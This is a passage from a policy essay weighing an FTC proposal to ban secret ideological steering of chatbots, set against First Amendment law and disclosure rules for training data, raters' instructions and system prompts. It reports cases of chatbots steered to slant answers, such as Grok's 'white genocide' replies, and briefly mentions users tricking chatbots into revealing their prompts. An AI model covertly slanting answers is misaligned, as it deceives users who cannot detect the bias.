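The FTC says that a company cannot excuse hidden steering because a state law required it. It adds that federal law implicitly overrides any state law that requires companies to deceive consumers, although the FTC Act contains no clause overriding state law. Its main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the legislature replaced in May 2026 with a version that takes effect in January 2027. The FTC thinks the new version could still make developers liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of AI. It argues that developers might protect themselves by altering accurate outputs without disclosing it.

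The option to disclose undermines this argument. If a company can satisfy the FTC by telling users that it has adjusted its model to comply with Colorado's law, it can obey both governments at once. Steptoe describes this approach.

That leaves the FTC with obstacle preemption, a looser doctrine under which a federal law overrides a state law that obstructs its purposes. Moriarty points out that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The agency could reply, as Arnold & Porter suggests, that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely because companies struggle to explain such adjustments fully. That may be true, but the natural remedy would be to act against companies that fail to disclose the adjustments, not to strike down the state law.

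No court has ruled on the theory. In April 2026, xAI sued over Colorado's original law and the Justice Department joined the case, but the department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection instead. The preemption claim can also be accepted or rejected separately from the rest of the proposal. The R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants the FTC to address states that interfere with interstate commerce but not to judge ideological outputs. Others could support the ban on secret steering without seeking to preempt Colorado's law.

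### The best case for a ban on secret steering

The case for a negative duty does not depend on the FTC's politics or its dispute with Colorado. A newspaper reader can learn the paper's leanings from its editorials and compare its coverage with a rival's, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal gets one reply and cannot see the instructions behind it. If the company has told the model to favour one side, nothing in the reply reveals the bias, so the user cannot allow for it.

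Hidden steering can happen easily. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing the chatbot to give a particular response on a political topic. Users noticed because the claims appeared in answers where they were irrelevant. An instruction that slightly changed the answers to relevant questions only might have gone unnoticed for months.

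A duty not to steer users secretly would leave companies free to disagree with each other and with the government. They could offer conservative, socialist or Catholic chatbots, and users could choose between them knowing each one's viewpoint. The duty would also apply to commercial influence. Szóka and colleagues, who oppose the FTC's proposal, accept that a chatbot may deceive people if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest. The FTC has long told search engines to label paid results for the same reason. Supporters of the duty can fairly ask why a hidden political instruction should not also count as deception. Critics answer that such an instruction concerns political speech, which American law protects far more strongly than advertising.

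Enforcers could also focus on what the company did, without ruling on every disputed fact. Suppose an investigator finds a training guideline telling raters to mark down answers that are unfavourable to one party, while the company advertises impartial political information. The guideline contradicts the advertisement, whichever party has the better policies. Such evidence would normally come from internal documents or whistleblowers, since a company that deliberately steers answers has good reason not to publish its instructions.

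The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that works on national security, supports the FTC in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) and would go further. FDD says that state-controlled media in countries such as Russia and China are over-represented in American chatbots' answers on international conflicts because these outlets publish a great deal and are free to read. It wants chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on such sources.

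This information would be useful, but disclosing it is a different duty from the one the FTC proposes. A developer may not know that foreign propaganda has shaped its model, so it may have no secret aim to disclose. FDD's label is practical when a chatbot has just searched the web and can list the pages it used. It is much less practical for what the model learned from training text, which developers usually cannot trace to a source.

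### No unsteered model to return to

The main technical objection to a ban on steering is that it assumes models are accurate or neutral by default, and that a company can depart from that default. Like the three advocacy groups, *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the technology law firm ZwillGen, argues that models have no such natural state. The same techniques that could introduce a political slant also teach the model to admit uncertainty. On this view, the FTC cannot object to steering in general without also objecting to the work that makes chatbots accurate.

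The FTC's test is whether a company has intentionally produced "a worse output in service of another objective". Applying it requires knowing what the better output would have been. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All of them put Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT chose Albert Einstein for the remaining place, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. None of these lists is wrong. The Washington Legal Foundation makes the same point by arguing that it is easy to say Ronald Reagan was the fortieth president but very hard to say which explanation of his election would reveal a bias.

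Users like to hear that they are right, so developers also train models not to flatter them. This overrides what the user seems to want in order to give a more accurate answer. The FTC treats the user's stated aims as normally consistent with accuracy, but here the two conflict.

These points are correct, but they rule out less than ZwillGen suggests. Deception under consumer law rarely depends on a product having a natural state. There is no natural recipe for a sausage, yet a butcher who sells sausages as pork when they are made partly with horse meat has deceived his customers. The comparison is between the product and what the seller said about it. ZwillGen's preferred approach is similar, since it wants the FTC to ask what a company claims about its system and whether the company has evidence for the claim.

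In some cases an investigator could also measure the effect of an instruction in the system prompt by asking the same few hundred questions with and without it and comparing the answers. The chatbot would not be neutral without the instruction, but the difference would show which way the instruction pushed its answers. The effect of a single training choice is harder to isolate, because thousands of choices interact and retraining a large model without one of them could be very expensive.

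The objection is stronger against the FTC's idea of an implied promise. If there is no standard for the best answer to a question about influential Americans, a company cannot have promised to meet one just by calling its chatbot helpful. A ban on secret steering is therefore easiest to defend when a documented instruction breaks an explicit promise, or when the steering makes the system get plain facts wrong, as with the German soldiers.

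The same objection applies to the FTC's unqualified exemption for hallucinations, because rewarding a model for guessing is also a design choice. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), in a joint comment with 20 other attorneys general, warns that such errors may become avoidable as the technology improves.

### When removing bias makes a model more accurate

The attorneys general agree with the FTC that consumers rely on what AI companies say and that companies should answer for it. But they disagree with its suggestion that efforts to prevent discrimination suppress accuracy. They cite a genetic test that predicts disease less well for non-white patients because its developers used data from too narrow a population. ZwillGen cites early facial recognition systems, which worked well on white men but worse on women and people with darker skin. Better training data made these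 systems fairer by making them more accurate for those groups.

The FTC could reply that not every correction works this way. Suppose 20 out of 100 loan applicants in one group will default, and 10 out of 100 in another. A perfect model would flag 20 people in the first group and 10 in the second. If the developer had to flag 15 in each, the model would clear five people who will default and flag five who will not. This fairness requirement would reduce accuracy, so the attorneys general go too far when they say that no change made to comply with the law does so.

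But discrimination laws seldom require equal results. A lender can generally keep a practice that has unequal results if it serves a legitimate business need and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well. Moriarty adds that Colorado's revised law measures bias against existing federal and state civil rights laws, which lenders, landlords and employers already have to obey. The law is also aimed at decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, so it gives a developer little reason to change what a chatbot says about the Vikings or about who is president.

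## The case against government standards for chatbot answers

People who oppose government standards for chatbot answers object to giving officials the power to decide which answers are accurate or fair. They can hold this view even if they think the answers are often neither. In the United States they rely on the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging free speech. They argue that it protects the company's interest in choosing what its chatbot says, the user's interest in receiving the answer, and the public's interest in having no official judge of truth.

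### The company's editorial choices

The leading precedent on editorial choice is the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited large social media companies' power to remove, demote or label users' posts. Texas openly sought to correct a mix of posts that it thought was skewed against conservatives. Its solicitor general told the Court that a platform could remove every post about al-Qaeda, but could not remove only the favourable ones.

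Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared the platforms to newspaper editors and parade organisers. She wrote that a company makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of views. She accepted that a few private owners may have great influence over public debate, but thought it worse for the government to decide when speech is unbalanced.

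The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) applies this reasoning to AI companies, which select training text, shape the model and write policies on what it may say. It also cites rulings on search engines. In 2014, a federal judge in New York ruled against activists who complained that the Chinese search engine Baidu left out pro-democracy material. A court had earlier treated Google's rankings as opinions about which websites matter.

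*Moody* is weaker support than its language suggests. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, and Justice Clarence Thomas called the Court's discussion of Facebook's and YouTube's feeds unnecessary. The passage about balance still shows how five of the nine justices would approach a state law that tried to correct political bias. But the majority left open the status of feeds that give users what they seem to want without applying the company's own standards. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose held that blocking speech is protected but recommending it isn't, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling.

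### The user's right to receive answers

The second interest does not depend on AI companies having speech rights. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the American readers' rights, regardless of whether the foreign publishers had any. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite this and similar cases to argue that people may receive information from any source, even if the government considers it false. They add that chatbot users also express themselves when they write prompts, supply documents and ask for changes.

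*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the listener's right perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting chatbot output. But it also raises the objection that the crash of a falling tree is not speech just because someone hears it, since nobody intended it to mean anything.

The comparison with a tree is not very convincing, because a chatbot's explanation of a tax proposal can inform or persuade the person who reads it. A government that bans the explanation for its content is controlling what people can learn. But the listener's right is a better argument against a law that removes answers than against one that exposes hidden steering. A user who learns that a company told its chatbot to favour one party can still read the answer.

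### No official judge of truth

In 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. He was lying, and a federal law made that lie a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

In the main opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. He reasoned that if the government could punish this lie, it could draw up an endless list of other subjects on which to punish falsehoods, like the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He thought public rebuttal was a better remedy. People had already ridiculed Alvarez online, and a fellow board member had called for his resignation.

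Opponents of government standards argue that if the government can't punish a deliberate lie about a plain fact, it should have even less power over a company's sincere but slanted account of history.

However, Kennedy wrote for only four justices. Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan supplied the other votes needed to strike down the law, on narrower grounds. They objected that it covered even barroom boasts, and suggested that Congress could write a better one aimed at lies that cause specific harm. They were much more worried about laws against false statements in subjects such as history, religion and social science than about laws against false statements of easily verifiable fact. Kennedy also left laws against fraud, perjury and defamation in place.

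Chatbot answers can fall at either end of this range. If a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose and the child is poisoned, the error is easy to verify and the harm is specific. A rule that makes a careless company pay for that harm closely resembles the laws Breyer accepted. A rule on how chatbots should explain the causes of poverty would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge.

Kennedy's argument that rebuttal can correct falsehoods also applies less well to chatbots. Alvarez lied to an audience that included people who could discover the lie, whereas a chatbot usually answers one person in private.

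### The newspaper comparison

The three groups ask readers to imagine the FTC's proposal applied to newspapers. In their example, an agency announces that newspapers claim to report the truth and that readers rely on them to do so. It then requires any newspaper that puts a hidden ideological aim ahead of accuracy to change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer that satisfies the agency. The groups think that almost everyone would see this as an outrage rather than as consumer protection, and that replacing the newspaper with an AI model makes no constitutional difference.

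Bias is harder to spot in a chatbot than in a newspaper, but press freedom does not depend on readers being able to detect it. A newspaper owner may privately tell editors to go easy on a friend, and American law gives no agency the job of checking whether the coverage is fair. Supporters of a ban on secret steering need to explain why AI companies should be treated differently, and the best explanation is that some of these companies have made specific promises about how they build their products.

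The groups also warn that a future FTC could use the same authority to declare that a chatbot's treatment of climate science, vaccine safety or American history suppressed accuracy. This would require new commissioners but no new statute. People who trust the current commission to identify ideological distortion therefore have to consider whether they would trust one appointed by their opponents.

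The groups think the current proposal is already one-sided because its examples of distortion include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "equity". It also follows an earlier presidential order on government purchasing that listed critical race theory and systemic racism among objectionable ideas.

The warning about future governments is persuasive, but its strength depends on how much a standard leaves officials to interpret. If the FTC may infer that every useful chatbot comes with a promise of the best possible answer, a later commission can decide what "best" means for answers about vaccines. A change of commissioners matters much less if the FTC can act only when a company's records contradict a specific promise.

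### Encyclopedias, Fox News and health books

The FTC has long had authority over publishers but has rarely used it to judge what they publish. Szóka and colleagues point out that in 1910 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* promised the "sum of human knowledge", and in 2003 Microsoft called its Encarta encyclopedia "trustworthy" and "accurate". In the 1960s and 1970s, the FTC brought cases against several encyclopedia publishers, including Britannica, over how they sold their books, but it did not examine whether the articles were impartial.

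In 2004, the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate Fox News for advertising itself as "Fair and Balanced". The chairman, Timothy Muris, declined, saying there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". The slogan was plainly marketing, but checking it would have meant ruling on Fox's coverage of many political disputes.

Health books have been the exception. In *Rodale Press* (1967), the FTC challenged advertisements claiming that the book *The Health Finder* would give readers the answer to any health problem. The agency said it was judging the advertisements, not the book. A federal appeals court set aside the FTC's order the following year because the agency had changed its theory during the case without fair notice, so *Rodale* is a weak precedent.

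In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), a federal court in Maryland considered a book that described a method for reversing type 2 diabetes in 28 days. The court would not examine whether the book's medical advice had scientific support, partly because Agora sold only the book and had no financial interest in any treatment it recommended. But the court found that two of Agora's advertising claims could count as deceptive. Agora had said that the method had nothing to do with diet, although part of it was entirely about diet, and that science had proved the method, although nobody had tested it.

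### Can an agency check the claim without judging the content?

Szóka and colleagues conclude that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". This is right about Fox's slogan but too broad as a general rule. In *Agora*, the court had to look inside the book to learn that it discussed diet, but it could do so without deciding whether the diet worked.

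The FTC's recent AI cases also involve checking what a product does. The three groups approve of its actions against Workado, which overstated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, and DoNotPay, which claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. Testers can check Workado's claim without taking a political position, because they can give the tool texts whose origin they already know and count how often it is right.

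What matters is therefore whether an investigator can check a claim without taking sides in a public dispute. Suppose a chatbot company made these claims in its advertising:

| Claim | What an investigator would have to check |
|---|---|
| "Scores 95% on this published test of drug doses" | The chatbot's answers against the test's answer key |
| "Doctors review our medical instructions" | Whether doctors reviewed them |
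| "We never tell our model to favour a party" | The system prompts, training guidelines and other internal records |
| "Fair and balanced" | Whether the answers treat each political dispute fairly |

The first three claims resemble those in *Agora*, while the last repeats the Fox problem. People may still disagree about the third when an instruction is vague and it is unclear whether it favours anyone, but an order to leave out one party's scandals would be easy to judge.

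ICLE doubts that the major companies have promised enough for anyone to show that they broke a promise. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic's terms tell users to confirm answers independently before relying on them. These warnings are a good defence against complaints about ordinary mistakes but a poor one against complaints about secret steering, because a company that admits its chatbot makes errors has not disclosed any deliberate slanting.

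ICLE also argues that bad chatbots lose out to competitors, and notes that Google quickly revised its chatbot after it produced ideologically charged falsehoods. But competition worked in that case because the errors were obvious in the pictures the chatbot generated. Users are much less likely to leave over a slant they can't detect.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Nobody at the company writes or reads a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) argue that words no person chose are a product, and that the company should be liable for them unless a human adopts them as their own. They accuse AI companies of claiming free speech when a state tries to regulate them and denying responsibility when someone sues. xAI told a court in Colorado that the outputs of its chatbot, Grok, are protected speech. But when Grok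 praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model.

This inconsistency damages the companies' credibility, but it does not defeat the free speech argument. Newspapers have First Amendment rights in their articles and still pay damages for libel. If a chatbot's answers are the company's speech, the company should be liable for them in the same way.

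Calling chatbot answers a product doesn't settle whether the First Amendment protects them either. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes how the scholars Kaminski and Jones distinguish two legal approaches, one that treats AI as a speaker and one that treats it as a product. But books and films are also products, and they have full First Amendment protection. The Supreme Court has extended protection to video games too, even though what appears on screen depends on what the player does.

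Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a more serious difficulty in *Moody*. If people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she reasoned, the algorithm carries out their editorial choice. But if a platform's owners use an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and rely on it to classify them, it is less clear that a human has made the choice.

Both situations can arise within one chatbot. A company that trains its model to say plainly that vaccines do not cause autism has made an editorial choice, even if the model picks the words. But when DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, nobody at DeepSeek had chosen any of them. Some deliberate restrictions may not qualify as expression either. Brown (2026) notes in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that under US law expressive conduct must convey a message that an audience would recognise,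 and users may see no message in a safeguard that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual.

The editorial argument is strongest against rules on deliberate ideological steering, which the FTC wants to police. It is weakest against liability for accidental errors, which the FTC mostly leaves alone. A duty of care to prevent chatbots from giving wrong medicine doses, for example, would interfere little with anything a company wants to express. The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose would be harder to defend in an American court because it would also require companies to draw on diverse sources.

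US courts have not settled whether chatbot output is speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, but Conway was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman suing OpenAI has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. She says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband.

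Scholars also disagree. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) cites one who argues that the First Amendment has never required a speaker to be conscious, and another, Amanda Peters, who argues that an AI editor does not serve the values behind free speech. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Barthold puts more weight on consequences, arguing that treating AI output as speech leads to a better system than letting the government decide which outputs to allow. His argument holds even if nobody at the company is the author of a particular answer, but it supports limits on censorship much better than it supports immunity when an answer injures someone.

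### What a right to information asks of governments

Opponents of government standards usually treat the right to receive information as a negative right, which obliges the government not to interfere with sources. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues, whom Brown quotes, fear laws restricting what chatbots may say about abortion, gender identity or climate change, because these laws would keep users from seeing arguments they might have found persuasive.

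Brown also discusses the philosopher Marciel, who bases the right on two interests. Citizens need good information to form their own political views, and they need their fellow citizens to be well informed because everyone has to live with the policies that others vote for. The second interest is a problem for anyone who wants to leave accuracy to consumer choice, because a careful user can switch to a better chatbot but can't make millions of other voters do the same.

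If an unregulated market leaves many citizens badly informed, the right could require the government to act. Marciel mentions public media, support for non-profit outlets, and even requiring private media to present different views fairly. Brown points out that the same reasoning could justify rules requiring chatbots not to spread conspiracy theories, to answer questions on controversial topics, or to give contrasting answers to the same question.

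American law once leaned towards this positive reading, when the Supreme Court in *Red Lion* put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters. But that ruling depended on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies.

Even if governments have a positive duty, it does not follow that they should judge answers. They could publish reliable data in forms that chatbots can use, pay for an independent public chatbot, or stop a dominant company from shutting out its rivals. Kagan's opinion in *Moody* expressly allows the government to use competition law to keep many sources of information available. These measures would give people better information without making an agency decide which account of a political dispute is correct, so a government should try them before it imposes balance.

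Public chatbots would not replace every rule on content, because they do not help a parent who has already followed another chatbot's wrong dosing advice. The positive reading therefore adds to the case for liability when a false answer causes serious, provable harm, but gives much less support to an official standard of neutrality.

### How far the argument depends on US law

The claim that companies have broad editorial rights is the part of the case most specific to the United States. Brown warns that reasoning about AI developers' speech rights centres on the United States, and that content rules may not be expressive at all. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information without interference by public authorities, and the legal scholar Marco Bassini sees no apparent reason to exclude AI-generated content from this protection. But the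 article also allows restrictions necessary in a democratic society, which leaves European governments more room to regulate.

European courts may also be more willing to hold companies responsible for what their systems write. In 2026, a Munich court provisionally ordered Google to stop showing an AI summary that falsely accused two publishers of running scams. Bhardwaj explains in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that the court treated summaries as Google's own statements, unlike search results, which point to other people's pages.

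A government in any country could appoint loyalists to the body that decides whether chatbots are accurate or impartial. American law deals with this danger mainly by denying officials the power to make such judgments. Britain gives Ofcom such power over broadcasters and relies on the regulator's independence and the courts to prevent abuse.

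## The case for disclosure of training choices

A disclosure law gives officials less power than a law on accuracy or balance, because they only need to check that a company has published what the law requires. Users and outside testers can then judge the answers themselves. The idea appeals even to some of the strongest opponents of government standards. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think the Constitution might allow a law that makes companies publish system prompts or a short standard sheet of facts about each model.

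The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, has filed a brief defending California's training-data law. In the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, legal fellow Stephany Kim argues that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know".

Supporters still have to decide what companies should disclose. A company can shape answers at several stages, and a document about one stage may reveal nothing about the next.

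### Training sources

A list of training sources can reveal that a model learned mainly from English text, or that the developer bought articles from one newspaper group but not from its rivals. It also helps outsiders interpret test scores. If a test's questions and answers were in the training text, the model may have memorised them, a problem called benchmark contamination. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that researchers raised this problem in a brief, arguing that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. That is a little too strong, because testers can learn a lot from a chatbot's answers alone, though without the data they often can't explain what they find.

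California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers must publish a summary covering 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, how much data they contain, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. The law does not specify how detailed the summary must be. OpenAI's summary names only broad groups of sources and says that the company began collecting data around 2018, and xAI's is also broad. A reader could not learn from either whether the model was trained on a particular newspaper.

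The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, for which the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. Companies must name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains from which they took the most material. For most companies, the list must cover the top 10% of domains by volume, but smaller companies can list fewer. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rule took effect in August 2025.

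A list of the domains in a model's training data would let outsiders start to check the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' claim that chatbots learn too much from Russian and Chinese state media. But it would not show how the developer weighted each source, because developers can filter a site heavily or repeat its text several times during training. A small source can also have a large effect on a subject that few others cover. For both reasons, the list would not let anyone predict how a model will describe, for example, a tax proposal.

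The main drawback of disclosure is commercial. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's complaint that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies develop their models. xAI has since argued that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account, while California replies that the company has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. California's argument is stronger as long as summaries stay as general as the current ones. Knowing how much of each source to use would help a competitor much more than a list of domains, and website owners can often see a company's data-collecting software in their server logs. Detailed lists would also help copyright owners sue, which gives companies another reason to keep their summaries vague.

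### Raters' instructions and written rules

The instructions a company gives its human raters can show priorities users would not guess. In 2022, OpenAI published the instructions it had used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness when they compared answers for training, but to put truthfulness and the avoidance of harm first in the final evaluations. Someone who knew only that people had rated the answers would have missed this difference, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants a duty of accuracy.

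Companies rarely publish the instructions they give to the people who rate their current chatbots' answers. Even if they did, two raters could read "prefer the more balanced answer" very differently. Developers also increasingly use other models to grade answers, so a disclosure law should cover the instructions for those models as well as those for human raters.

Companies have more reason to keep detailed grading rules secret than a list of websites. The rules are expensive to write and easy to copy, and those about weapons or fraud might help an attacker find the point at which a chatbot starts to refuse. A law could let companies withhold those parts while requiring them to publish what they tell raters about politics, medicine and sources. A company could then hide a political instruction in the safety section, so someone independent would need to check what it withheld.

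Written behaviour rules are easier to obtain. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document on how the chatbot should behave and why. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed by default on contested political questions, but says that this does not justify false balance. Outsiders can judge the chatbots against these documents. If Claude volunteers its opinion on abortion, for example, a critic can point out that Anthropic says Claude should generally avoid doing so.

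The rules can't show how well a model follows them, and they are too general to settle many cases. Anthropic also trains Claude on more specific guidelines, so the constitution is not a complete account of what the company wants.

Both companies publish these documents voluntarily and could stop. They have some reason to stop, because a detailed public promise gives a regulator or a plaintiff something definite to enforce. This is a good argument for making publication compulsory, since a voluntary system exposes the most open companies to the greatest legal risk.

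### System prompts

A system prompt is the most direct record of what a company currently wants its chatbot to do. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, show that old versions are useful too. Within months, Anthropic's published prompts went from permitting some sexual or violent themes in fiction to ruling out graphic content. In a single week of July 2025, xAI removed an instruction allowing Grok to be "politically incorrect" and added one telling it not to rely on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or the company. Researchers could date xAI's changes because the company had put the prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that records each edit.

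Most companies keep their prompts secret, and some instruct the chatbot not to reveal them. They worry that publication would help users get around safety rules or help competitors copy their work. These concerns are reasonable, but secrecy offers limited protection because online communities already trick chatbots into repeating their prompts and post collections of the results. Official publication would give ordinary users a text that the company has confirmed, while adding little to what a determined attacker can already get.

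Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people and found that 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts. This includes 68% who definitely wanted it and 21% who said it depended on the situation, such as whether the chatbot was giving legal, medical or financial advice. Only 27% wanted to see full prompts, and 23% preferred summaries. Most wanted transparency even though 73% considered security risks a valid concern.

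The three advocacy groups cite the 89% as evidence of strong public support. With 109 participants, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the result. But nine in ten participants used AI at least weekly, so the survey shows little about people who rarely use it. Participants also said what they would like, which is different from what they would read. Journalists and researchers would probably be the main readers of published prompts. They need the full text, whatever most users prefer, because a company could easily leave an embarrassing sentence out of a summary.

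Experts also disagree about how much a system prompt achieves. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers and sorted their claims about what prompts can do. Some papers report that stating values in a prompt makes unsafe or biased answers less common. Others report that models follow values built in by their developers more reliably than values a user defines, that prompts can themselves introduce bias, and that people who write prompts often can't predict the effect. Neumann and colleagues warn that governments could get a "false sense of control" by regulating the text of prompts.

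The review collected claims and did not measure how often prompts work. Papers that seem to contradict each other may both be right about different models or tasks. The disagreement is a serious problem for a government that wants to require a particular sentence in every prompt, because the rule is useless if models ignore the sentence. It is less of a problem for disclosure, because a journalist who finds an instruction to go easy on a minister has evidence of what the company wanted, even if the model only partly follows it.

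Neumann and colleagues point out that when a bank builds an assistant on OpenAI's model and adds its own prompt, each company may be unable to see all of the other's instructions. A disclosure law that covered only the model's developer would miss the bank's prompt. Disclosure would also have to cover every part of a prompt, since the version of its prompt that Anthropic publishes omits the instructions on web search and citation.

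Another option is to send system prompts to a regulator in confidence. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, one of the policies in the review, calls for companies with the most powerful models to include these prompts in their reports to the EU's AI Office. This protects secrets, but users can't see the prompts and must again rely on officials to judge them, which disclosure was supposed to avoid.

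### Test results and filters on web sources

Test results describe a chatbot's actual answers, so they are closer to what users care about than any set of instructions. A company could report how often its chatbot gives a wrong medicine dose, or whether it refuses more questions about one party than another. But the three advocacy groups oppose requiring companies to report benchmark scores yet, because researchers keep finding that tests don't measure what they are supposed to. The groups would use benchmarks to check companies' existing advertising claims. That seems sensible for now, since a government could use an official list of tests to impose its own definition of bias.

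Companies can choose which tests to report, and a good average can hide a poor result on one subject. Publishing the questions lets outsiders repeat a test, but it also lets developers train on the answers. An independent tester can prevent this by keeping some questions secret, although users then have to trust the tester.

Filters on web sources need separate disclosure, because a chatbot that searches the web can give a slanted answer even if its training was fair. Users can see which sites an answer cites but not which ones the system excluded. A list of blocked and favoured sites would expose a crude filter, such as the instruction xAI briefly gave Grok in February 2025 to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. It would reveal less about ranking, which changes with each query and may depend on another company's search engine. Full details of the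 ranking method would help spammers, as search companies have long argued. A list of sites blocked for political or commercial reasons would carry much less risk.

### A chatbot that softens criticism of a government

Suppose a company wants to stay on good terms with a government that has jailed 40 journalists. A user asks the company's chatbot about press freedom there. It replies that "some journalists have faced legal proceedings" and that the government cites national security. Both statements are true, but the user comes away with a much milder picture than the facts support. The company could have produced this answer in several ways:

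| What the company did | What would expose it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Told the model in its system prompt to avoid harsh language about the government | The full system prompt | Training sources and raters' instructions |
| Told raters to mark down answers that "disrespect public institutions" | The raters' instructions | The system prompt |
| Repeated state news reports many times in the training text | A list of sources with the weight given to each | A summary by broad category, such as OpenAI's |
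| Blocked newspapers run by exiles from web search | The list of blocked sites | Any disclosure about training |
| Trained the model on sample answers written in a soft tone, with no written instruction | The sample answers, or a comparison of the chatbot's replies | Prompts, behaviour rules and raters' instructions |

A law that covered only system prompts would expose the first method and encourage companies to use the others. But moving an instruction from the prompt into training takes time and money and involves more people. A company might need to show its grading instructions to hundreds of raters, any of whom could leak them. Partial disclosure therefore makes secret steering harder, though not impossible.

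Disclosure also works only if someone recognises what an instruction means, and "Respect public institutions" sounds harmless in a long rulebook. A tester could find out what the instruction does by asking the same questions about several governments with similar records. If the chatbot says that other governments "jailed" journalists, but that journalists in this country "faced legal proceedings", the difference is hard to defend. This test works for all five methods, including the last, but it does not show that the company intended the result. A model could pick up the same soft language from the news in a country where state media publish most of it.

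Szóka and colleagues think users can do this kind of checking themselves by asking competing chatbots the same question and comparing the answers. This would often reveal that one chatbot is unusual, but not if every company selling chatbots in the country had given in to the same pressure. And few people would think to compare answers unless they already suspected something. Published instructions and outside tests are useful together because a test can reveal a slant and the instructions can help explain it.

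### What American courts allow

Under US law, a government that makes a company publish information is regulating the company's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply. The default is strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts may use the *Central Hudson* test, which requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The easiest test for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which allows it to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome.

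Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so, because the information was factual and would keep the advertisement from misleading people.

*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) narrowed that rule. California had ordered licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post notices saying that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The notices were accurate, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because they concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

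Lower courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones. Courts later struck down warnings that the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate might cause cancer, because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, but the judges suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies.

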